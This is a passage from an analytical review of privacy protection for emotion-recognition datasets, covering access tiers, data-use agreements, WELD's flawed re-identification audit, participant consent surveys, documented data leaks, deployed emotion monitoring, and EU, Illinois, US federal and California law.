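A laboratory cannot recall a published dataset, so the protection has to work against attackers who may have better software and more enrolment recordings in ten years. Differential privacy provides this if the laboratory calculates ε across all of a person's data and keeps it small. The added noise can reduce accuracy only modestly for an average over many participants, but for minutes of individual gaze or EEG, it would remove most of the useful information. A larger total ε would require less noise but guarantee little protection.

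Learned masks keep recordings useful for the task their developers chose, but the evidence that they protect privacy is only as strong as the attacks used to test them. Ibragimov and colleagues found 50 papers on defences for headset motion data, including gaze. Of these, 26 tested only against attackers who did not know about the mask, 11 tested only against attackers who did, and five tested against both. Attackers who knew about the mask consistently did better.

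Of the 50 papers on these defences, 42 address hiding identity, and only one addresses preventing software from inferring mental or emotional states. Masks for emotion datasets should hide identity while preserving emotional information, but a laboratory that adopts one of the gaze, heart or brain masks above would have to measure for itself how much of that information remains.

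## Access tiers and data-use agreements in released datasets, and surveys of participants

Masking a recording may not hide who was recorded, and heavy masking may leave the recording of little use for studying emotion. Many makers of emotion datasets therefore control who receives the recordings. They set up access tiers with different conditions and may ask recipients to sign a data-use agreement, a contract that limits what they can do with the files.

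### Five levels of access

Open download lets anyone copy the files without giving a name. For the multilingual part of the 2026 VoicePrivacy contest, Miao and colleagues link to emotional speech in four languages on public websites, so every team can test its anonymiser on the same clips. Open download is free for researchers, but it does not stop attackers, and the dataset's makers cannot recall copies or find out who has them.

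Registration requires users to give their contact details and accept terms before downloading. Users who register for *SPORC*, a podcast collection without emotion labels, agree not to use it for malicious purposes or profit and not to pass it on. Registration takes a few minutes and leaves a record of who downloaded the files. That record may deter casual misuse, but an attacker can give false details.

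Some dataset makers decide who gets access. AMIGOS's *Dataset Access* page offers brain and body signals, under a research-only licence, to users who request a username and password. For IEMOCAP, USC SAIL's *release form* accepts only academic e-mail addresses, which staff at the university laboratory check by hand within three to five days. The laboratory does not share the dataset for commercial purposes, to protect participants' privacy.

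Requiring an academic email address keeps out most of the companies that hold recordings of named people, such as call centres and smartwatch makers. It is less effective at keeping out people who know the participants, because many participants in emotion datasets are students, and their classmates or colleagues may well have academic addresses too.

Other dataset creators require a signed agreement. StressID users sign a licence before Chaptoukaev and colleagues send them a link and a password. According to RECOLA's *Academics and non-profit organisations* page, applicants must be associate or full professors and provide a signed licence and proof of a permanent post. Jammot and colleagues describe egoEMOTION as publicly available, but recipients must be permanent staff of an academic research institution and sign a Data Transfer and Use Agreement. The team restricts access because others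 could misuse the recordings for behavioural profiling or targeted advertising. It also encrypts the files for transfer.

Requiring a permanent member of staff to sign the data-use agreement gives the dataset's creators a named person to hold responsible, and a professor has a reputation to lose. But a signature does not prevent theft from the recipient's computers, or stop a laboratory that obtained the data honestly from later comparing it with recordings of its own participants. The requirement mainly burdens doctoral students, researchers on short contracts and people outside universities, who need a permanent member of staff to apply for them. That person is then responsible for files that other members of the group use.

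The most restrictive tier lets researchers analyse the recordings only on the holder's system. They submit code or connect remotely, and take away results instead of files. To match a participant to a known person, an attacker would have to bring recordings of that person onto the system, where staff could notice them. Researchers cannot freely use their own tools and equipment, and they depend on the holder to keep the system running.

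The holder must also check any output before it leaves the system. An average over many people usually reveals little about any one of them, but a trained model can reveal more. In the federated-learning experiments, attackers inferred speakers' gender from model updates alone.

### The terms of eight datasets

Approved users can obtain files from all eight datasets in the table. K-EmoCon (2020), a set of sensor recordings from conversations, has a user agreement, and users must request access again for each new version. The workplace dataset WELD has the most detailed list of banned uses.

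| Dataset | How a researcher obtains it | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Academic e-mail address, which staff check by hand | No commercial use |
| AMIGOS | Username and password on request | Research only |
| K-EmoCon | User agreement, and a request for each version | Users must cite the dataset and its paper |
| StressID | Signed licence, then a password | Non-commercial research; no attempts to identify participants |
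| RECOLA | Licence and request from an associate or full professor | Free for academics and non-profit organisations |
| egoEMOTION | Contract with permanent academic staff | Recipients must follow the contract's terms of use |
| MSP-Podcast | Five-year contract between institutions | Internal, non-commercial research; no onward sharing |
| WELD, full data | Committee approval, ethics approval and signed agreement | No re-identification, employment decisions, surveillance training or sale |

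Chaptoukaev and colleagues also tell StressID users not to modify or add to the data in ways that further expose participants' identities. WELD prohibits combining its data with any other dataset to infer identity, a method known as a linkage attack.

These bans limit privacy research. Read strictly, they forbid experiments that test how easily an attacker could identify the participants, even if the researchers never publish a name. A dataset's maker could permit such tests separately, perhaps with participants who have agreed to take part. Without such tests, the maker has to estimate the risk from experiments on other datasets.

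### Copies outside the tier

People who download a dataset from a third-party site may never see the conditions on its original makers' page. Miao and colleagues, for example, link to a copy of EmoDB, a collection of acted German speech, on the data-science website Kaggle. If the makers later correct the dataset or remove a speaker, the copy stays as it was.

Derived files also circulate. One public upload contains embeddings, transcripts, speaker numbers and gender for nearly 89,000 MSP-Podcast clips, and readers can browse it without signing the dataset's contract. An attacker could use the transcripts to find the original podcast episodes.

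By 2025, MSP-Podcast contained more than 400 hours of recordings from audio-sharing websites, under licences that permit distribution, according to the summary of *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025). Because the audio was already public, the contract mainly controls access to the selection of clips and their emotion labels.

Distributing copies also limits a participant's right to withdraw. Chaptoukaev and colleagues tell StressID participants that withdrawing cannot affect copies that other research teams already have. K-EmoCon requires a separate request for each version, so its makers know who has the latest release, but this does not remove older copies.

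### A data-use agreement, clause by clause

The University of Texas at Dallas shares MSP-Podcast under a standard contract from FDP, a partnership of US universities and federal agencies (FDP, 2019). The university's form for version 1.10, which has 104,267 speaking turns, is one such contract. According to VoxKitchen's *msp podcast* page, part of a guide for speech developers, the user's institution must sign a free licence to get access.

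| Subject | Terms for MSP-Podcast | What the university could check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Internal, non-commercial research | Published work, but not private use |
| Users | One named scientist and authorised staff | Little, because it receives no list of staff |
| Re-identification | No specific clause | Nothing, unless someone publishes a match |
| Security | "Appropriate" safeguards | Little, because it has no right to inspect |
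| Deletion | No instructions | Nothing |
| Breach notice | No clause | Only leaks that become public |
| Trained models | No clause | Models that the recipient publishes |

The purpose clause is broad enough that a team could use the clips to train a speaker recogniser instead of an emotion recogniser, as long as the work is non-commercial research. The university has already filled in the project description, so applicants do not have to explain what they want to study. By contrast, WELD applicants must submit a one- or two-page proposal with their question, methods and intended outputs, and a committee can refuse the request or grant only part of the data.

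The rules on who may use the data are ambiguous. The main text allows the recipient's students to work with the data, but an attachment limits use to the recipient's employees. Many doctoral students are not employees of their university, and they do much of the work on speech datasets.

A recipient needs the university's written consent to give the data to anyone else, unless the law requires disclosure. The university can act on this clause if a copy appears online under the recipient's name, but an anonymous upload would be much harder to trace. One remedy is to give each recipient a slightly different version of the files, so that the university can tell whose copy was leaked.

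The lack of a clause against re-identification matters less if the recipient's work would break another rule, such as the limit to research. But a university team that matched the speakers to celebrity recordings for a study could argue that it had followed the contract. An explicit ban would remove that argument, though it would not make matches done in private easier to detect.

The standard contract gives the provider 30 days to review a manuscript to confirm that it protects the data. The university waived this right for MSP-Podcast, which spares authors a delay but removes the only scheduled check on what recipients do with the data.

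The contract lasts five years. For instructions on what to do with the data when it ends, the standard text refers recipients to an attachment, but the university has written "N/A" there. The recipient may keep one copy for legal record-keeping and to verify its research. Even a clear deletion rule would depend on trust, since a recipient can sign a certificate of deletion and still have a forgotten backup.

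Trained models are the hardest to control. WELD's agreement forbids recipients to train facial-recognition or emotion-recognition systems intended for surveillance, but its access rules let them share models trained on the data under any licence they choose. A recipient could train a model for research and publish it, and an employer who never signed the agreement could then use it to monitor staff. To close this gap, the agreement would have to require recipients to publish models only under a licence with the same ban.

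Officials of the two institutions sign the MSP-Podcast contract, so it does not depend on one scientist staying in the same job. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) lists Carlos Busso at Carnegie Mellon University, although the contract form names him as the provider's scientist in Dallas. The podcast speakers are not parties to the contract, and it gives them no role in enforcing it.

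### Releasing altered or derived recordings

Dataset creators can also divide the data by content and give more people access to a less revealing version. Bridge2AI-Voice, a US project that collects voices for health research, does this by separating derived features from raw audio. This limits what a casual user can hear, but the features can still identify people, as the experiments on voice, gaze and daily-life sensors showed.

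Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *DEEMO*, built an emotion dataset from 500 post-match interviews with 207 athletes, collected from YouTube. They blurred the faces and altered the voices by changing the McAdams coefficient, a setting that shifts a voice's resonances, to disguise the speaker while preserving emotion. They describe the result as identity-free.

The 2026 voice contest casts doubt on this description. One of its baseline anonymisers, B2, also changes the McAdams coefficient, but it removed almost none of the speaker's identity and a good deal of the emotional information. According to Miao and colleagues, B2 raised the attacker's equal error rate (EER) on the test recordings only from 3.9% to 4.7%. On the development recordings, the attacker did slightly better on altered speech than on the original. The emotion score fell from 71% to 53%.

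Li and colleagues may have used different settings, so these figures do not directly measure their dataset. But an attacker may not need the voice, because the dataset includes transcripts and the original interviews are on YouTube, usually with the athlete's name in the title or on the screen. Searching for a distinctive sentence could lead to the video. The athletes spoke in public, so the attacker would mainly learn the emotion labels and the notes on their body language.

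### WELD's four levels of workplace data

*WELD* came out of a monitoring programme at a Chinese technology company. Four ceiling cameras filmed an open-plan office with about 60 desks, and software estimated seven emotions from each visible face, at most once every ten seconds. The data covers 49 people over 30 months. Its author, Xiao Sun, divides it into four levels:

| Level | Content | How long the holder keeps it | Who can obtain it |
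|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Video | 30 days | Nobody outside the company |
| L1 | Face images and identity embeddings | 90 days | Nobody outside the company |
| L2 | Emotion scores for single video frames, with an internal code | Up to five years after the project | Researchers with a signed agreement |
| L3 | Hourly averages, with a random code from P01 to P49 | Permanently | Everyone, or approved researchers only |

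The last row reflects a contradiction between the description of the levels and the access rules. The description places L3 in a public archive under a licence that allows non-commercial copying, but the access rules make only a small sample public, with 14 days of data from each of five people. Peer reviewers get a link to the full L3 data for 180 days, and other researchers must apply. If the full data is public, anyone can download it without agreeing to the ban on re-identification.

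The boundaries between the levels are also unclear. The L3 files include 725,676 scores from single frames, with the time rounded to the hour, although the table of levels assigns such scores to L2. *WELD* also offers researchers 1,000 video frames under a signed agreement and suggests running other emotion-recognition software on them. That software would need images of employees' faces, which the top two levels are supposed to keep inside the company.

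A committee of three decides on applications within 14 working days. Sun sits on it with the company's data-protection officer and an academic from another institution. The committee promises to publish each year how many applications it approves and why it refuses others. This is more open than the procedures the other seven datasets describe, though two of the three members belong to the organisations that produced the data.

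The tiers protect employees from outsiders but not from their employer. Recipients who sign the agreement cannot use the data for decisions on hiring, pay or dismissal. The company already has the cameras and can link faces to names, so it does not need to sign. It notified staff in writing that it could use the data for internal management as well as research. Staff could decline to take part, and *WELD* reports no adverse consequences for those who declined, but it acknowledges that the employment relationship may make consent less than voluntary.

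Participants can withdraw their data after release. The dataset's maker then removes their records within 30 days, publishes a new version and notes the removal in a public list of changes. Approved recipients also get a list of the codes of participants who have withdrawn. This procedure is more thorough than StressID's, but anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and see which code has disappeared. If they also know who withdrew, as a colleague might, they can identify that person's records in the old copy.

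### WELD's re-identification audit

Sun reports two checks of whether an attacker could identify people in the L3 data. The first, a test of k-anonymity, grouped the records by participant code, month, hour of the day, and weekday or weekend. The smallest group had eight records and the median group had 91. *WELD* compares these figures with a common minimum of five.

But all the records in each group come from one participant, because the participant code is one of the attributes used for sorting. Eight records from P07 at 10 a.m. on weekdays in May do not hide P07 among eight people. The audit counted repeated measurements of the same person, so it is not evidence of k-anonymity.

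The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the dataset. A month has at most 23 weekdays, so a group of hourly averages could contain no more than 23 rows. A median of 91 means the audit must have counted single frames. At least one of the 49 participants has only one record, so the smallest group should have contained one record, unless the audit left that person out.

In the second check, a simulated attacker tried to find one employee's code, knowing when that employee was present and the whole group's average mood for each day. The attacker succeeded in 6.4% of 10,000 attempts, which *WELD* describes as indistinguishable from a chance level of 5/49, or 10.2%.

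A single guess among 49 people would be right 2.0% of the time. If the attacker made one guess per attempt, the 6.4% success rate is more than three times the chance level, and the attack worked to some extent. A chance level of 10.2% would be correct if the attacker could name five candidates per attempt, but then the attack did clearly worse than guessing, since random variation over 10,000 independent attempts would typically change the rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. An attack that does worse than guessing is a poor test of how well the data resists a better attack.

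Elsewhere, *WELD* reports a different result for its simulated attack, a score of 0.504, where 0.5 means guessing. This result is based on a comparison with 1,000 random trials. *WELD* doesn't explain in either description why the attacker would use the group's average mood, which reveals little about any individual.

A colleague could use a simpler method and compare the days on which each code appears in the files with another employee's holidays, business trips or first and last day at work. Suppose each employee is in the office on half of all days, independently of the others. If the colleague knows whether the employee was present on n particular days, the expected number of other employees with the same pattern is 48 / 2ⁿ. With ten days, this is about 0.05, so the right code would usually be the only match.

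Real attendance is less random, because most people are at work on an ordinary Tuesday, and the cameras may miss someone who is there. The colleague would need to know about more than ten days, or about more unusual ones. But the dataset covers 575 days, and 27 of the participants appear on fewer than 60, so knowing roughly when one of them worked there may be enough to identify that person.

*WELD* also reports that the software overestimates anger on neutral Asian faces, and that the participants with the highest anger scores tend to have thicker eyebrows or downturned mouth corners. A colleague who knows what a participant looks like could use this description to narrow down which code is theirs. Because of the same error, a colleague who found the right code would see a false record of anger, in some cases covering many months.

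### What participants agree to release

Lee, Kang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding Privacy Risks and Perceived Benefits in Open Dataset Collection*, studied how participants view these risks. The team, at KAIST in South Korea, recruited 100 students for a four-week emotion study and paid them about $85 each. The students wore a heart sensor and a fitness band. A phone app recorded data such as their location, app use, and the times of calls and messages, but not their content, and asked about their mood and stress at least ten times a day.

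Before recording, the team explained that it would remove identifying information and publish the data. Each student could release everything or exclude certain types of data. Eighty-five chose full release and 15 excluded some data, most often their location, app use or notifications. In StressID, 62 of 65 participants agreed to full release, including video of their faces.

These shares probably overstate the general public's willingness to release such data. Both groups had already volunteered for a study, and people who strongly object may never sign up. The KAIST students also came mostly from one research university, and several said they wanted to help science or their institution.

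Most students agreed to release all their data, even though they rated the importance of protecting personal data at 6.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and the importance of contributing to science at only 4.1. Students who chose full release and those who did not showed no significant difference in how comfortable they felt about releasing each type of data. However, the second group had only 15 students, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

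Lee and colleagues suggest several reasons. Payment was the strongest motive for taking part, at 5.7 out of 7, and it was certain, while any harm was distant and hard to imagine. Having a choice may also have made students less cautious, an effect psychologists call the control paradox. One student said the offer to exclude data made them trust the researchers, so they decided full release would be fine.

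After the study, the team asked the 15 students who had excluded data whether they would release everything for about $8 more. Three said yes. One who refused called the researchers "cheapskates" and said a higher offer might change their mind. The sample is small, and the students were answering an interview question, so their answers are weaker evidence of behaviour than their original decision to exclude data.

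Most students did not have an accurate picture of the risks. Some worried that the researchers could read their messages, although the app did not collect the text. On the same scale, students rated their comfort with public release at 3.3 for message logs and 4.8 for heart rate. Only one of the 100 students excluded heart rate. Researchers can identify people by their heartbeats in laboratory experiments, but the students thought more about what the data would reveal about their social lives than about whether someone could identify them from it.

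The student who excluded heart rate also withheld questionnaires on stress and depression. He said he had some symptoms of depression and feared that someone close to him would recognise his data if another project at the university used it. Allowing only academics to access the data would not help him, because the people he worried about were academics or students.

### Whether the recipient and purpose matter

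Access tiers control who receives data and what they may use it for, but the KAIST study did not test whether these conditions change people's willingness to share. Students could choose which data to release but not who would receive it. A direct test would ask similar participants to share data with different recipients, such as a university, a hospital or an advertising company, and compare how many agree in each case.

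The interviews suggest that who receives the data matters to some people. One student considered the study somewhat risky and said he would have decided differently if another institution had run it. Survey respondents were slightly more concerned about their data being used for other purposes (4.5 out of 7) than about surveillance (4.0) or intrusion (4.3).

The students also rated their trust that the team would not share data with third parties at 5.7 out of 7, although the team had told them it would publish the data. They may have been thinking of their names and contact details. If they did not realise that publication means sharing with everyone, their consent to publication is weak evidence that they would let anyone have the data.

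Lee and colleagues propose dynamic consent, in which participants use an online system to change their permissions during and after a study. A participant could allow university research but withdraw permission for commercial use. If researchers download the dataset, the change would affect only future recipients and those who comply with a request to delete their copy. A data holder that keeps the recordings on its own system could apply the change to everyone at once.

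## Recorded breaches, deployed emotion monitoring and the law

There appears to be no public record of anyone, outside a research test, identifying a participant in an emotion dataset or matching an unnamed voice or gaze recording from a research collection to a named person. But journalists have identified people in leaked voice assistant recordings, and researchers have kept using biometric datasets after their creators withdrew them. Several companies have run software that estimates emotion from voices or faces.

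### Why a re-identification could stay hidden

An attacker with a copy of a dataset can match its recordings to named people on a private computer without the dataset's makers or participants knowing. Someone who missed out on a job because an employer found their stress ratings would probably never learn why. A university that caught a staff member identifying speakers might not have to tell anyone, since agreements such as the one for MSP-Podcast have no clause requiring notice of a breach.

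Outsiders usually hear of a re-identification only if the person responsible publishes it, which a blackmailer or an employer would not do. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available location data from the dating app Grindr, which contained no names, to identify the phone of Jeffrey Burrill, a senior official of the US bishops' conference. Burrill resigned, and the case became known because The Pillar reported it.

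The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. If one re-identification in 100 became public, there would be about a 5% chance that 300 could happen without any becoming public. But there may be few cases to find, because emotion datasets are small and someone who wants to harm a particular person has easier sources, such as social media.

### Leaked voice and therapy recordings

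In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings, most of them in Dutch, from a contractor's employee who checked transcripts to improve Google's speech recognition. Google had not linked the clips to user accounts, but some speakers mentioned addresses and other personal details. VRT's reporters used these details to find several speakers and play them their recordings. Google said the leak broke its data-security policies.

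This is the documented case closest to re-identification from a speech dataset. The reporters did not need speaker recognition, and a voice anonymiser would not have removed the spoken addresses.

Health companies have lost control of even more sensitive material. In 2024 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database belonging to Confidant Health, a US telehealth company, that included audio and video of therapy sessions. In Finland, a hacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients from the psychotherapy company Vastaamo and in 2020 threatened to publish therapists' notes unless the patients paid. The notes were text with names attached, so the hacker did not need to re-identify anyone, but the case shows that criminals will blackmail people with records of their feelings when they know whose records they are.

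### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets for recognising faces or people. The makers of two of these datasets had withdrawn them in 2019: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which held about ten million photographs of 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC, which held footage from eight cameras of more than 2,000 people walking across Duke University's campus.

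The DukeMTMC researchers also broke an agreement with their university's ethics board, which had approved recording in a defined indoor area and releasing the data on request. They filmed outdoors and put the data online without restrictions.

Researchers kept using both datasets after the withdrawals, because others held copies or had published edited versions under new names. Models trained on the photographs also stayed available, some under licences that allowed commercial use, although Microsoft had limited the photographs to non-commercial research. Neither dataset has emotion labels, but copies of emotion datasets circulate in the same way.

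US regulators have since ordered some companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the FTC alleged that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and had not fully carried out parents' deletion requests. Each case involved one company that had collected the data itself. A similar order against hundreds of laboratories in different countries would be much harder to enforce.

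### Emotion monitoring in operation

Call centres offer some of the clearest examples of deployed emotion monitoring. In 2019 the *New York Times* described Cogito software that analysed calls at the insurer MetLife. It showed agents a heart symbol to prompt them to sound more empathetic, and a coffee cup when they sounded tired. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints (roughly €700,000) that had used software to estimate callers' emotions from recorded calls and decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back.

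From 2020 to 2023, Amazon sold the Halo, a wristband with an optional feature that rated how positive and energetic the wearer sounded during the day. The wearer first recorded a voice profile so that the software could ignore other people, so the device combined emotion inference with speaker recognition. Amazon said the wearer's phone analysed the speech and then deleted it.

Other forms of monitoring resemble emotion inference but measure something else. Burger King announced in 2026 that it would introduce Patty, a chatbot in employees' headsets. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), it tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", which does not require estimating how anyone feels. InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes truck cameras that use software from Visage Technologies to check the driver's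 face for signs of tiredness or lost concentration. It also cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that about 60% of large companies use monitoring software, but this software mostly tracks keystrokes, screen activity and location.

| System | Date | What it estimates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogito at MetLife | Reported 2019 | How agents and callers sound | In use when reported |
| Hungarian bank's call analysis | Fined 2022 | Callers' emotions | In use before the fine |
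| Amazon Halo | 2020–2023 | Wearer's tone of voice | Discontinued |
| WELD office cameras | 30 months of data | Employees' facial emotions | Ran in a Chinese company |
| Visage driver cameras | Reported 2026 | Tiredness and attention | In use |
| Burger King's Patty | Announced 2026 | Use of polite words | Rollout announced |
| Meta's listening wearable | Reported July 2026 | Wearer's feelings | Patent only |

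In 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure cloud service would stop offering software that infers emotion from faces. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what an emotion is and the difficulty of generalising from facial expressions.

### Patents and sales claims

Companies often patent devices they never sell. Toohey (2026), in *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings*, describes a device that would infer emotion partly from sighs and laughter. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) adds that the device would transcribe the wearer's speech and analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing. Although MediaPost writes that it "will record" people, neither report identifies an actual product.

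The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that patent records show interest in workers' emotions at Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, though this is not evidence that the companies use such monitoring. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists body temperature, sweat and bathroom visits among the things employers can track, but does not show how many do.

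Sales forecasts are even weaker evidence. Chowdhary and colleagues cite a projection that the emotion AI market will reach $42.9 billion by 2027, and they list hiring, cars, advertising, education and policing among the fields that use it. The projection does not measure how many people these systems monitor or how often anyone acts on the results.

Employees have reason to care even about emotion-monitoring systems that do not yet exist, because an employer could add emotion software to cameras and headsets already in place. About 70% of people in a Pew Research Center survey opposed emotion recognition at work, according to InternetUA.

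### What the main laws restrict

The table shows which activities each law limits. Its US entries cover only some of the federal and state rules that could apply.

| Law | Collecting | Sharing | Using |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, emotion ban | No | Only the supply of banned systems | Yes, at work and in education |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Yes, for listed biometrics | Yes | Mainly sale and other profit |
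| US Justice Department rule on bulk data | No | Yes, with six countries | No |
| California AB 1883, from January 2027 | Neural data from employees | No | Yes, by employers |

### The GDPR on biometric and health data

The GDPR covers personal data from recording to deletion. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to process it, and must meet stricter conditions under Article 9 for special categories of data. The list of special categories includes health data and biometric data used to uniquely identify a person, but not emotions.

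An ordinary voice recording is not automatically special-category data, but a speaker embedding becomes so once someone uses it to identify the speaker. Answers to a depression questionnaire are health data, and so are the many heart and brain recordings that reveal something about a person's health.

Universities can still collect and share emotion recordings with participants' explicit consent, or under EU or national law that permits research with safeguards such as pseudonymisation. An organisation that matched the recordings to names without the participants' agreement would rarely have a lawful ground for doing so. But the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so it might not cover an acquaintance who identified a participant at home and told nobody.

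### Pseudonymised data after EDPS v SRB

Whether a dataset counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this in EDPS v SRB on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could link a code to a name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the Board should have told people that Deloitte might receive their comments.

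The Court held that pseudonymised data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to identify the people, taking account of cost, time and available technology. But the comments remained personal data for the Board, and its duty to tell people about recipients arose when it collected the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

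A voice is harder to separate from its owner than a written comment labelled with a code. If a laboratory shares StressID audio with a call-centre company that has recordings of named customers, the company could compare the two, so the audio may well be personal data for the company. The same files might not be personal data for a small laboratory with no such recordings, although interviews and videos on the internet could also serve as enrolment recordings.

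A data-use agreement could affect the answer. In the earlier Breyer case, the Court treated a means of identification as not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it requires disproportionate effort. It is unsettled how much weight a contractual ban on re-identification carries, because a contract is not a law and a recipient can break it unnoticed.

The Court has also held that data can become personal when its holder makes it available to someone who can identify the people in it. This rule is hardest to apply when a laboratory posts recordings for anyone to download, because the laboratory has to consider every company or acquaintance who might have another recording of a participant.

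### The EU ban on emotion inference at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, and the supply of systems for that purpose. It makes an exception for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* traces the ban to the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between institutions and students. A company that violates the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

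The ban has been in effect since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit it to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. It therefore does not cover software that estimates mood only from the words of an email. It also does not cover systems that detect physical states such as pain or tiredness, so driver-fatigue cameras remain lawful under this rule.

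Call centres may estimate a customer's anger but not an employee's. The guidelines allow a narrow exception for training, provided that the results do not reach human resources staff or affect the employee's pay, promotion or assessment. Software like Cogito's analyses both sides of a conversation, so a European call centre would have to separate the customer's side from the employee's.

The exception for health and safety is also narrow. The Act's explanation, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives therapeutic systems as an example. According to the European Commission, general monitoring of employees' stress or burnout does not qualify. An EU employer that ran WELD's office cameras for internal management would almost certainly break the ban.

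Lawyers differ on whether the EU AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions also covers predicting their intentions, such as an intention to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of an emotion-recognition system also covers intentions. Freshfields adds intentions in brackets in its summary of the guidelines.

The ban does not stop a university from collecting an emotion dataset, sharing it or training a model on it. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act also lets companies infer emotions in shops, games and advertising if they comply with other rules.

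*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to delay some of those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Emotion recognition that the ban does not cover counts as high-risk and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, explains that the amendment delayed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

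The emotion ban did not change. It still applies from February 2025 in the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Only the newly added bans, which concern sexual images and child sexual abuse material, start on 2 December 2026.

Companies that use lawful emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. This and the Act's other transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A shop that estimates visitors' moods therefore has to inform them, but does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

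The European Union's amendment also lets more developers process special-category data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Developers could use such data to check whether an emotion recogniser makes more errors for one ethnic group. The safeguards include limits on access and onward sharing.

### Illinois biometric law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry. A private organisation must tell people why it is collecting such data and for how long, and obtain a written release. It generally needs consent to disclose the data, and may not sell it even with consent. It must delete the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met, or within three years of the person's last contact with the organisation, whichever comes first.

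People can sue under the Act without waiting for a regulator. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since an amendment in August 2024, a person can recover only once from an organisation that repeatedly collected their data in the same way.

The list leaves out much of what emotion datasets contain. A speaker embedding made to recognise someone is probably a voiceprint, but a plain audio recording is not, and the Act does not mention gaze patterns, heartbeats or brain signals. An eye tracker that stores only gaze direction would probably fall outside the Act, while one that creates an iris template would be covered. The Act does not restrict emotion inference itself, but it could apply to software that estimates emotion by measuring face geometry.

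The Act also does not cover many universities. It exempts public bodies and financial institutions subject to a federal privacy law, and federal judges in Illinois have treated several private universities as financial institutions because they handle student loans.

### Bulk transfers from the United States

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data took effect on 8 April 2025. It restricts certain commercial dealings that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or people and companies linked to them, access to Americans' data. The rule applies when the dealings involve biometric identifiers from more than 1,000 people, or health data from more than 10,000, within twelve months.

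Above those limits, a US company may not sell or license the data to a covered recipient. It may hire a covered supplier or employee who will have access to the data, but only if it takes specified security measures. If it sells the data to a buyer in another foreign country, it must forbid the buyer from passing the data on to the six countries.

The rule covers bulk data even if the company has anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted it. Under the European approach, by contrast, whether the law applies can depend on the recipient's ability to identify people.

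Few emotion datasets are large enough to reach the rule's limits. The rule excludes data lawfully available to everyone through widely distributed media, such as the podcasts behind MSP-Podcast, and exempts federally funded research. It matters more to a headset maker or smartwatch company with recordings of millions of customers.

### California's law on workers' emotions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The bill sets no starting date, but state laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*), so as of December 2026 employers have a few weeks left to comply.

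From then on, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict employees' emotional states or collect their neural data. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) covers private companies, state and local government, and the University of California. It exempts some work on aircraft, defence and space where a federal law or contract makes the monitoring reasonably necessary.

The law is broader than the EU ban in that it also covers tools that do not use biometric data. An employer that used AI to estimate employees' moods from their messages could violate it. The law does not prohibit ordinary video surveillance, location tracking, time recording or listening for polite words, as long as the software draws no conclusion about emotion.

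The section is less clear about what an employer may do for safety. Under one clause, it does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", which could be read as allowing emotion inference for that purpose. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* reads the clause more narrowly, treating safety tools as lawful only if they do not perform the banned functions. The Assembly analysis of an earlier draft supports this reading, but the legislature later changed the wording.

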